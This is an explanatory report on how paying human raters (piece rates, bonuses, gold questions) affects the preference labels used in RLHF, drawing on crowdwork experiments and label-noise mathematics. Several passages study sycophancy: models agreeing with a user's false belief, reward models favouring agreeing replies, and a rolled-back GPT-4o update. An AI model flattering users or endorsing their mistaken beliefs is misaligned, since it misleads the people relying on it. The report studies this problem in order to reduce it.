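# Does Paying People for Feedback Improve or Distort the Signals Used to Align AI?

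## What feedback trains AI models, and how could payment change it?

Companies train AI systems partly on people's opinions of the systems' answers. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first acquires its general abilities by predicting huge amounts of text. It can then write fluently but has no particular tendency to be useful, truthful or safe. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend, and a good part of it consists of asking people which answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those.

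Some of these people are paid, as contractors, crowdworkers who pick up small tasks on an online platform, or members of a survey panel. Others press a thumbs-up button while using a chatbot for their own purposes. The developer wants careful, honest judgments from people who resemble the model's users, and payment could make each of these qualities more or less likely. Payment can persuade someone to spend an hour closely reading answers they would otherwise never have looked at, but a paid rater may also click through them quickly.

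### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human judgments, scores highly. Developers usually start with a model they have already tuned on examples of good answers, then proceed in four steps.

1. The developer takes a prompt and has the model write two answers. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will surely clear up their cold and asks how many to take. Answer A explains that antibiotics do nothing against a cold. Answer B goes along with the user's belief.
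2. A rater, meaning anyone who judges model answers, paid or not, reads both and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label.
3. The developer collects many such labels and fits a reward model to them. This is a second program, which gives any answer to any prompt a score.
4. The developer trains the original model against the reward model. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

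Answer B is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. If raters like B a little more than they should, the reward model will also favor sycophancy in answers no rater has seen, because it generalizes from a limited number of human judgments. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), but both methods are based on the same statistical formula.

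That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change these percentages. Fitting the reward model means using the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. If raters pick A in 60% of comparisons, the gap that best explains their choices is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

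The formula rests on the strong assumption that one number can sum up everything good and bad about an answer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that preferences must then be transitive: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Real raters can easily break this rule, for instance by weighing accuracy in one pair and tone in the next.

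The formula also uses a single set of scores for everybody. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, interpret the probability as the split of opinion in a whole population, with each label a random draw from it. And the preference has to stay the same while the developer measures it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual assumption as a fixed preference with noise added, so that averaging enough labels recovers the preference. They doubt that this assumption always holds, since the same person may judge differently under different working conditions.

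Payment can affect whether these last assumptions hold. People who sign up for paid work are not a random sample of a chatbot's users, and a rater who is thinking about the next bonus may judge answers differently than they would at home. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the fitted score as representing whatever the rater actually used to judge the given examples, and the mathematics does not guarantee that this was quality.

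### Paid labels, user feedback and other signals

Paid labeling means buying judgments from contractors, crowdworkers or survey panelists. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 40 screened contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, according to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of university course slides. Each ranking produces many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. Paying for labels also gives the developer control over how they are made. It can choose the raters, write the instructions, pick the prompts and require a comparison even when both answers are dull.

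Organic feedback means the unpaid signals that users give while using a product, such as thumbs, votes, edits and follow-up messages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, which was part of a GPT-4o update that the company rolled back within days. Unlike a preference label, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually rates a single answer without comparing it to a specific alternative. But the user knows what they wanted from the exchange, while a contractor reading a stranger's prompt has to guess.

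That closeness may make feedback more sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that this happens when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, though they did not test it. A user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it, whereas a separate rater may know that it is false. If the conjecture is right, it applies to nearly all organic feedback, because users almost always rate answers to their own questions. It would apply equally to paid raters whom a developer asks to write their own prompts.

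AI models are now trained on feedback from AI judges and automatic checks as well as from people. An AI judge is a model that compares or grades answers, often by applying rules people have written. When answers can be checked automatically, a program can grade them by running code against a set of tests or passing a proof through a proof checker. Neither method needs a rater for each label, so there is no rater whose pay could distort that label. But people are still needed to judge qualities that tests can't measure, such as whether a reply to a grieving person was kind, and to decide whether an AI judge's verdicts resemble those of the people it stands in for.

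Developers combine these signals. OpenAI trains on several, aiming for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules of behavior and liked by users, and it notes that the signals' relative weights affect the result. The damage from a bad batch of human labels therefore depends on how heavily they are weighted and whether another signal counteracts them. In the antibiotics example, a factual check could still favor answer A even if the raters preferred B, but for a question about whether to quit a job, there may be nothing to check the answers against.

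### Ways of paying

Piece-rate pay gives the rater a fixed sum for each label. It is simple to run, but it rewards speed. At 20 cents a label, a careful rater who spends a minute on each comparison earns $12 an hour. Spending only 20 seconds on each would raise that to $36 an hour if the developer never checks the work.

Hourly pay removes the temptation to rush, since finishing sooner earns nothing extra. But it doesn't reward care, and a rater can spend the full hour only half focused. So in practice managers combine hourly pay with targets or supervision, and a strict target can bring back the pressure to rush that piece rates create.

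A bonus is money paid on top of a base rate. It is a form of performance-based pay when it depends on measured quality, but quality is hard to measure. Some developers check raters by mixing in gold questions, which have known answers. Others use agreement pay, which rises when a rater's answer matches other raters' answers. Liu and colleagues work out how well such contracts can perform when the developer can observe quality only imperfectly.

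Credits are non-cash rewards, such as free use of a product, points, vouchers or access to a better model. A company can offer them to ordinary users, whose feedback then falls somewhere between paid labeling and organic feedback. A user who gets extra messages for every ten ratings is in effect paid a piece rate. Credits also attract different people than cash does, since extra messages are worth most to those who already use the product heavily.

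### Three routes from payment to the label

Payment can change who gives feedback. An offer of money brings in people who would not have volunteered, and its amount and form determine which people. The resulting problem is selection bias, error that arises when the people who give feedback differ from the people whose views are wanted. For example, if specialists prefer the accurate answer 70% of the time and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time, a pool with 70% specialists favors the accurate answer in 61% of comparisons. With 30% specialists, the figure falls to 49%, so the less accurate answer ranks higher even though every rater judged carefully and sincerely.

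Which of those pools is biased depends on whose views the developer wanted. It presumably wants specialists to judge medical facts, but probably not the tone of a birthday message. Payment can widen a pool that would otherwise consist of enthusiasts, or narrow it to people who find the rate worthwhile, and we can't predict which effect will be larger.

Payment can also change how hard raters try. Economists treat this as a problem of hidden action because the developer sees a rater's clicks but not how closely they read. Higher pay can improve feedback through extra effort only on effort-responsive tasks, where working harder produces better results. Checking a date in a history answer is effort-responsive because a rater who looks it up will do better than one who guesses. Choosing between two equally good jokes is hardly effort-responsive, so higher pay would do little except increase the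 time raters spend on it.

Finally, payment can change whether raters report what they think. A rater may read both answers closely, conclude that A is better and still choose B because they expect the client, the reviewer or the other raters to prefer it. Paying raters for agreement encourages this whenever they suspect that their own view is unusual. But payment could also make raters franker, since someone with a secure wage and no stake in the outcome may be more candid than a volunteer who wants to please a company they like.

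A single payment scheme can move these three in opposite directions. A large bonus for matching a supervisor's answers might make raters read more closely but also teach them to suppress their own opinions. Their labels would then score very well on any measure of consistency.

### Random and systematic error

How much payment affects the trained model depends on the kind of error it adds or removes. Random errors favor no kind of answer and increasingly average out as labels are added, while systematic errors favor one kind of answer and remain no matter how many labels are added.

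Liu and colleagues give the simplest useful description of a rater who sometimes stops paying attention. The rater judges a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the items with care and flips a coin on the rest. If p is the true preference probability, the chance that a careful judgment favors answer A, then the chance that the recorded label favors A is

P(label = 1) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

When η = 1, the labels reflect the true preference exactly, and when η = 0, they are coin flips that carry no information about it. The model assumes that raters are equally likely to take care on every item. This is optimistic, because tired raters almost certainly take the least care on long and difficult items.

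In the antibiotics example, if careful raters prefer the accurate answer 60% of the time and 20% of the labels are coin flips, the accurate answer still wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. But if that 20% of labels always go to the flattering answer, perhaps because hurried raters respond to a friendly opening line, the accurate answer wins only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, and the ranking reverses.

Training makes the contrast much starker. The papers by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk and by Shapira and colleagues both analyze an idealized version of RLHF. In it, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their scores and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The last column below applies this rule to a model that initially gave both answers equally often, with an illustrative λ of 0.1.

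| The labels | Comparisons the accurate answer wins | Fitted score gap | Accurate answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | +0.41 | 98% |
| 20% coin flips | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| 20% always favor flattery | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

Real training stops short of this ideal, and real models choose among far more than two answers, but the effect is in the same direction. Optimization turns a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behavior in the model, so it matters a great deal which answer most labels favor.

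Biased labels of this kind reverse a ranking most easily when the preference is close. The ranking flips once their share exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), which is about 17% for a 60–40 preference (p = 0.6) and 44% for a 90–10 preference. In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the preference was unclear for most pairs, so a small bias could flip many rankings.

Random error pulls the result toward 50%, leaving it η(p − ½) away. In the example, this shrinks a lead of 10 percentage points to 8. The standard error of an average of n labels is roughly 1/(2√n), however careful the raters are. Putting the lead two standard errors clear of a tie therefore takes about 100 labels when everyone is careful and about 156 when η = 0.8. In general, random error multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/η², which is 1.56 at η = 0.8, 4 at η = 0.5 and 25 at η = 0.2.

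Raising η from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the labels needed by about a fifth, so a developer could pay up to 27% more per label for that extra care and get the same precision without spending more overall. If a 27% raise produced a smaller improvement in care, the developer would do better to hire more raters at the lower rate.

Methods for correcting noisy labels also require 1/η² times as many labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels and then divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of labels that are flipped. Half of coin-flip labels are wrong, so ε equals (1 − η)/2 and the divisor equals η. Dividing by η removes the bias toward 50% but magnifies the remaining noise, which is why more labels are needed. According to the guide, ε is between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation, equivalent to an η between 0.9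 and 0.6. When ε is 0.2, a developer needs nearly three times as many labels.

Experiments broadly support the idea that models tolerate random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers replaced some labels in a public dataset with random ones, trained reward models on it, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs on which guessing scores about 0.5. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, close to the result with no added noise. It fell to 0.757 with half of them random and to 0.532 with all of them random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, about a third of which differed from their noise-free versions. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, but slightly less neatly. The underlying theory predicts that trend only for a larger number of comparisons.

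Carelessness that looks harmless in the attention model may still bias a reward model toward one kind of answer. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped the winning and losing answers in a share of the labels. Swapping 16% halved the average score gap for a small reward model, while a larger one needed 33%. At 50%, where the labels were pure noise, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.39, against 0.16 for clean labels. So a reward model can come to rely on a crude cue like length when the labels contain too little real signal. Hurried people may use the same cue, in which case the coin-flip assumption is wrong from the start.

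Collecting more labels does not correct systematic error. If 48% of 100 labels favor the accurate answer, the result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. With 10,000 labels, the same share is four standard errors below 50%, and the developer can be confident that raters prefer flattery, even though a fifth of the labels produced the whole reversal.

Tilts of this sort appear in working reward models. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on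 prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment doesn't show whether the raters behind those models were flattered, rushed, mistaken or badly paid.

Raters' errors can also be correlated without all being in the same direction, and a large workforce then provides less information than the same number of independent raters would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose the correlation as an illustration, since nobody has measured it for RLHF. Their concern is distressing work, but all the raters on a project can also share a pay scheme. If that scheme rewards a shortcut, many of them will find the same one and agree with each other while they use it.

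## Does higher pay make raters more careful?

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether higher pay improves the quality of work. Both used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks, such as tagging images, usually for a few cents or dollars each. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied workers' pay and found that better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them any better. These workers also thought the work was worth more, so the higher rate apparently felt no more generous to them than lower rates felt to others. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues offered some workers an extra dollar and got better work from them, even when the dollar came with no conditions.

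If Mason and Watts's result holds for people who judge AI answers, doubling the pay per label will get a developer its labels sooner, but the same share of them will be careless. If the later result holds instead, the extra pay raises η, the share of items a rater judges with care.

### An extra dollar for finding typos

Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 common spelling mistakes inserted. Workers accepted the task for 50 cents, and the researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of six conditions. Some workers heard nothing about a bonus, some would get an extra $1 whatever they did, and some would get the extra $1 only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Within each of these groups, some workers were also told that they would get the 50 cents if they found at least one typo, and every article had one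 in its opening lines.

That guarantee meant workers didn't have to worry about rejection. An employer on Mechanical Turk can normally reject poor work, leaving the worker with no pay and a lower approval rating, which can shut them out of other tasks. The table gives the average number of typos found, compared with workers who had neither a bonus nor a guarantee.

| Bonus | No guarantee | Guaranteed base pay |
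|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% of the typos others found | +1.3 | not significantly different from +1.3 |

The two bonuses improved the work by about the same amount. Neither result is very strong on its own, with p-values of 0.036 and 0.042 after a correction for multiple comparisons. The conditional bonus was much cheaper because fewer than half of the workers earned it. The researchers spent an average of 97 cents per worker when the bonus was conditional and $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar. Each extra typo found cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one.

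Why would anyone work harder for a dollar they were going to get anyway? Ho and colleagues suggest that ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk is already partly performance-based, because workers fear rejection. They write a worker's expected benefit from producing work of quality q as

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about their chance of getting each payment. If the base pay is certain for any finished task, its term is the same for careless and careful work, so raising p gives no reason to try harder. If careful work makes rejection less likely, then the more money is at stake, the more that care is worth.

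This explains why workers found 1.5 fewer typos when their base pay was guaranteed. It explains the effect of the unconditional dollar less well. That dollar should have made little difference to workers with guaranteed pay, yet the averages in the table imply that it led them to find about 1.5 more typos. Some workers may have doubted the guarantee, or people may try harder for an employer who pays well.

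Workers in the first experiment learned of the bonus only after accepting the task, so they may have worked harder to repay a pleasant surprise. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which workers judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They recruited a pool of workers first and showed each of 800 people only one version of the task, so that the better-paid versions couldn't attract different people. Workers who knew in advance that they would earn $1.50 did better than those who earned 50 cents, and so did workers who expected 50 cents and then heard about an extra dollar. The two better-paid groups did not differ significantly, so surprise was probably not the cause. Workers who could earn the extra dollar only by getting 80% of the pairs right did better than everyone else.

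### Why some bonuses do nothing

The same one-dollar bonus made no significant difference when Ho and colleagues tried it on two transcription tasks. In the first, 220 workers transcribed handwriting, and those without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. In the second, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, but none of the three bonus targets raised it significantly. Workers may have been unable to make out the words, however hard they listened.

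Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus can improve quality only if the task is effort-responsive, meaning that more effort produces better work. They used time as a rough measure of effort. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the image task. In the transcription tasks, time and quality were not significantly related. They therefore recommend that employers first run a cheap pilot, paying a few people a flat rate and plotting their time against the quality of their work.

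Such a plot can mislead because conscientious people may both take longer and find more typos, even if making a hasty person slow down would not help them find more. The rule is also based on only four tasks in this study, although Ho and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments that reached a similar conclusion.

The size of the bonus also matters. In another proofreading experiment, adding a 5-cent bonus to the 50 cents did not improve the work, but bonuses of 50 cents and $1 did. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) had found little benefit from most of the schemes it compared, except some that tied pay to other workers' answers. The bonus in that study was 3 cents on a base of 30 cents, which workers may not have thought worth the extra effort.

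*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. But the smallest bonus was 4 cents on top of a base of 1 cent, which may already have been enough to get workers' best efforts, and the study had no group without a bonus for comparison. Workers also did two tasks in a row, and they tried harder and did better when the bonus rose for the second task, but tried less hard and did worse when it fell. This fits Mason and Watts's observation that people judge a rate against what they have come to see as normal. A labeling project that cuts its rates halfway through may get less careful work from then on.

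The target also affects how many typos workers find. Ho and colleagues told some workers that they needed to find five typos to earn the dollar, and others that they needed to find 25% of the typos other people found. The article had 20 typos, so the second target could never be more than five. Yet workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they did not know how many would be enough. A target of 100% produced no significant improvement, and some workers may have given up on it.

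The original conflict with Mason and Watts still needs explaining. Ho and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found no benefit from higher pay used easy tasks or gave extra instructions. Workers who already know what counts as acceptable have less reason to fear rejection, so higher pay does less to make them more careful. This explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues offered it after seeing the results.

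### When payment weakens other motives

All of these workers had come to a marketplace to earn money. People with other reasons to do a task may react differently to pay, and a small payment can make them do worse.

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a test of 50 reasoning and calculation questions. Every student got 60 Israeli shekels for attending. One group of 40 got nothing more, while the other groups earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The students with no extra pay answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those who earned 0.1 shekels per correct answer averaged 23.1, and those who earned 1 or 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1.

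They found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among pairs of high-school students who went door to door collecting for charity. There were 30 pairs in each condition, and all the students heard that the charity's work was important and that everyone would see how much they had raised. Pairs who got no share collected 239 shekels on average, those who kept 1% collected 154, and those who kept 10% collected 219. So even the larger payment did not raise more than the appeal to the students' goodwill and reputation did alone.

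The harm from small payments is well known but not firmly established. The drop in performance compared with no payment had a p-value of 0.0875 in the test and 0.098 in the charity collection, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Much of the drop in the test came from students who hardly tried. Of the 40 students offered the tiny payment, 11 got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with 6 of the 40 offered nothing. Among the rest, the averages were 30.7 with the tiny payment and 33.1 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that 1 shekel worked better than 0.1 was far stronger (p = 0.0004).

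Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn money for each question their worker got right. Of these, 46 chose to give up a tenth of their earnings to pay the worker 0.1 shekels per answer, evidently expecting a small payment to help.

Pay might hurt performance by changing what people think an activity is for. A student who was solving puzzles out of pride or curiosity may now see them as a badly paid job. People might also take the offer as information about themselves or the task, for instance that the work must be unpleasant if someone has to pay for it. Dessí and Rustichini (2011), in *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, tested both explanations and found that the first fitted their results better overall.

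Psychologists describe the loss as a displacement of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. In a 1971 experiment, Edward Deci let students play with a puzzle, paid some of them for solutions in a second session, and then stopped paying. The students who had earned money then spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Later experiments found this effect mainly when the activity was interesting and the reward depended on performance, but not when people received a fixed sum. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that most of this research measured what people chose to do after the payments ended, and little of it measured how well they worked while they were being paid.

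Research on performance is less worrying. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) summarizes several reviews, which agree that financial incentives improve performance on dull work but disagree about interesting work. In 2011, Rogstadius and colleagues studied pay and intrinsic motivation on Mechanical Turk, starting from the idea that people might do better work if they saw it as helping others. Stronger intrinsic motivation improved quality, while higher pay led workers to do more tasks but not better ones. The two motives also seemed to reinforce each other rather than one displacing the other.

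So the risk is greatest when a developer offers a small payment, tied to results, to people who already enjoy giving feedback. A contractor who compares chatbot answers all day to pay the rent probably has much less intrinsic motivation to lose.

### Volunteers and paid workers on the same task

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared paid workers with volunteers. Volunteers for Planet Hunters examine graphs of the brightness of distant stars. When a planet passes in front of a star, the star dims slightly, and the volunteer draws a box around the dip. The researchers took graphs that volunteers had already marked, some with artificial dips added so that the right answer was known, and gave them to 356 workers on Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned each worker to be paid per graph, per mark or per minute, regardless of the quality of their work.

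| Group | Average pay per hour | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | none | 50 | 1.25 | 66% | 52% |
| 2 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% |
| 3.3 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% |

Workers paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph, and were more accurate. Paying per graph is the closest equivalent to paying a fixed price per preference label, and workers paid this way were the fastest and missed the most planets. Hourly earnings were close enough that the form of payment probably caused most of these differences.

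Workers paid per mark drew 41% more marks than those paid per minute, and a larger share of their marks were wrong. Mao and colleagues suspected that these workers might "see" more planets without being consciously dishonest. Whatever the cause, the error is systematic. A fixed price per comparison doesn't favor answer A or answer B in this way, but a developer who paid raters for each flaw they reported in an answer would probably get reports of flaws that weren't there.

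The comparison with volunteers is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to volunteer. The volunteers included keen amateur astronomers and used a somewhat different interface, with extra questions that may account for some of their time. On the easiest graphs, their marks were correct less often than those of workers paid by the graph or the minute. On the hardest, they did better than workers paid by the graph or the mark. Experience or enthusiasm could explain this as easily as the absence of pay.

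The researchers also asked the paid workers why they had stopped. Many said they were unsure whether their work was good enough, and some feared it would be rejected, although the payment did not depend on accuracy. Their answers support Ho and colleagues' view that workers on this site treat ordinary pay as conditional.

### Bonuses in AI data work

Two more recent experiments used tasks closer to the everyday work of preparing data for AI. Laux and colleagues had 307 people look at 100 photographs of building entrances and say whether each entrance was wheelchair accessible. Some had detailed rules, such as a maximum doorstep height and a requirement that ramps have handrails. Others had incomplete rules, or only a general standard that a wheelchair user should be able to enter without help. Half the conditions offered a £3 bonus on top of base pay of £4.50. To earn it, a worker had to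 be right on at least 8 of 10 photographs that the researchers picked at random afterward.

Accuracy was 85.6% with detailed rules and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus raised accuracy much less, from 78.2% to 80.1%, and this improvement was statistically significant only among people with detailed rules. People with both detailed rules and a bonus did best, with accuracy reported as 86.7% in the paper's results section and 87.5% in its abstract. People with the bonus also spent 27% longer on each photograph.

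The experiment's design partly explains the advantage of detailed rules. A researcher used those same rules to decide the correct answers, so people given only the general standard could lose points for accepting a ramp without a handrail, even though they had never been told that ramps needed one. But the same problem arises whenever a developer has a particular standard in mind and explains it badly, because raters can't earn a bonus by trying harder to follow a rule they haven't been told.

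In the other experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, with deliberate errors, and presented them as figures an AI system had extracted from company reports. Half of the participants were offered a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how many errors people caught.

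Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. The first explanation is plausible, because if one person in ten wins £0.75, the average bonus is 7.5 pence, about 4% of the base pay. By contrast, Ho and colleagues' proofreaders earned an average bonus of 47 cents on base pay of 50 cents. The prize in the photograph experiment was also attainable, since someone with 80% accuracy would have had roughly a two-in-three chance.

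Lack of knowledge may also have mattered. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. People might compare two numbers again if they were paid more, but higher pay wouldn't help them catch an error if they didn't know which emissions count.

The design of the task did affect people's answers. When participants had to type in the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Preference labeling could develop a similar bias if raters had to explain one choice but not the other. Paying more for every label would not remove the extra work that makes one choice less attractive.

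In another experiment, higher pay sometimes reduced crowdworkers' accuracy in labeling information about disasters. The innovation foundation Nesta describes the result in a short summary without figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or what caused it.

### Can more effort improve a preference label?

Developers often pay for preference labels at a flat rate. In a typical example, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on training models from human feedback, paid crowdworkers 25 cents for each pair of answers they compared, assuming a comparison took about a minute. Whether a higher rate or a bonus would have produced better labels depends largely on what the raters were judging.

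In some comparisons, a rater can check which answer is correct. Suppose a user asks for a program that averages a list of numbers. Answer A is tidy and well explained but crashes when the list is empty, while answer B is plainer and works. A hurried rater may pick A for its appearance, but a rater who tests both programs on an empty list will find the crash. Raters can also check dates, quotations and calculations. In these cases, if raters know how to check, extra effort can change which answer they pick, so it may remove systematic error as well as random error.

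Other comparisons, such as a choice between two birthday poems, depend on the rater's taste. Payment may get someone to read both poems, but it can't do much more. Two people can disagree about the poems without either making a mistake, so, as Liu and colleagues note, preference data usually has no true label. Without one, there is no measure of quality to plot against time, so the simple pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend won't work here.

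Much labeling falls between these cases, since raters apply a standard the developer chose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes such raters as an extension of the designers' judgment and gives InstructGPT as an example. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Effort can help these raters apply the standard correctly. The photograph experiment suggests that a developer in this position should write clear rules before spending money on bonuses.

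The gap between the two answers matters as well. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, build effort into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

The parameter θ measures the rater's commitment, from 0 for random choices to 1 for full attention. If higher pay raises θ from 0.5 to 1, the better answer's share of the labels rises from 52% to 55% when the answers' scores differ by 0.2, from 73% to 88% when they differ by 2, and from 92% to 99% when they differ by 5. Extra care therefore changes labels most when one answer is clearly better to an attentive rater but a careless one could easily miss the difference.

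Liu and colleagues found in earlier work on preference datasets that many real comparisons are close, so this model predicts a modest benefit from effort on much of the data. But it assumes that a distracted rater has the same preference as an attentive one, only with more noise. In the programming example, the distracted rater prefers the wrong answer, so paying for attention could help much more than the model predicts.

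Only an experiment could settle how much higher pay improves preference labels, and a search found none that randomly assigned raters of AI answers to different levels of pay. The closest is a study by Liu, Cai and colleagues, in which 90 people each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by answering two gold questions correctly. For half of them, these questions looked like all the others, while for the rest they contained an instruction to pick a particular answer.

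Participants who passed the disguised checks were right on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, so the disguised checks were somewhat better at identifying careful raters. But the researchers offered everyone the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the money made anyone more careful. They also chose pairs with clear answers, where care is easiest to measure.

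This gap is less surprising given how researchers usually set pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with the help of AI, and found that researchers usually set pay by rule of thumb, without explaining the amount. To measure the effect of pay on preference labels, a developer would need to randomly assign raters to different rates after they had agreed to take part, as Ho and colleagues did, and give them all the same pairs of responses. Including both programs, which raters can test by running them, and poems, which they can judge only by taste, would show whether higher pay helps on the programs, where effort should matter most.

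## Can pay be tied to quality when there is no right answer?

Ho and colleagues could tie a bonus to proofreading quality because a word is either misspelled or it isn't. Preference labels usually have no such correct answer. If 70 out of 100 careful readers prefer one birthday poem to another, a bonus for "accuracy" would penalize the other 30 for their taste.

The developer can't judge raters by the finished model either. As Liu and colleagues point out, companies mix each rater's labels with other people's and with AI-generated data before training, so they can't trace a flaw in the model to one careless person. A bonus therefore has to depend on something the developer can observe, such as whether a rater agrees with a known answer, an expert, other raters or their own earlier choices. None of these is the same as quality, so a bonus gives raters a reason to increase their agreement without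 giving better feedback.

### Known answers and expert opinions

A developer who mixes gold questions into the work can pay a bonus to raters who get, say, nine out of ten of them right. This rewards attention to every item as long as raters can't tell which ones are gold.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues describe two practical problems with gold questions in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. If the developer has only a few, workers see them repeatedly and learn to spot them. Writing more is expensive, because people usually buy labels for items whose answers they don't know. The paper cites a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 1,000 labels would see about 32.

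They also ran an experiment in which crowdworkers drew boxes around all the faces in photographs. Bonuses paid after the task did not improve the work, and neither did higher pay for photographs with more faces. The only standard method that helped was visible gold, which shows workers how accurate they have been as they work. The best version also gave warnings and bonuses based on the results, and it raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with no visible gold. Workers may have needed feedback on their mistakes more than they needed money. But the face task had right answers. If workers were corrected on their choice between two poems, they would learn the developer's taste.

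For preference data, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary items. If people split evenly on a pair, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they read it. If a gold question looks unusual, raters can read it carefully and rush the others. To find suitable pairs, the researchers use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer answer A, then select the pairs for which this probability is furthest from 50%. In most of the six existing datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest having human experts remove unsuitable questions, then using between a few tens and a hundred of those left.

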